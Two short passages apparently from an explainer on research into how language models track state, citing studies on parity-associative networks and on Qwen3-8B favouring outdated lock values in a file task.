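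Matching an algorithm's predicted pattern also doesn't prove that a network runs that algorithm. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* calls these patterns "necessary, but not sufficient". The patterns show that the network combines information from longer and longer blocks, but not how it composes two blocks. The researchers suspect that parity-associative networks do some of this composing by memorisation or rules of thumb, which would help explain why they do less well on longer lists.

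The state a model reports may not be the one that guides its actions. In the file task of *Computation, Not Memory*, messages said that a lock had changed but didn't give its new setting. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers about the locks favoured the outdated value, and its answers and actions depended on different parts of the prompt.
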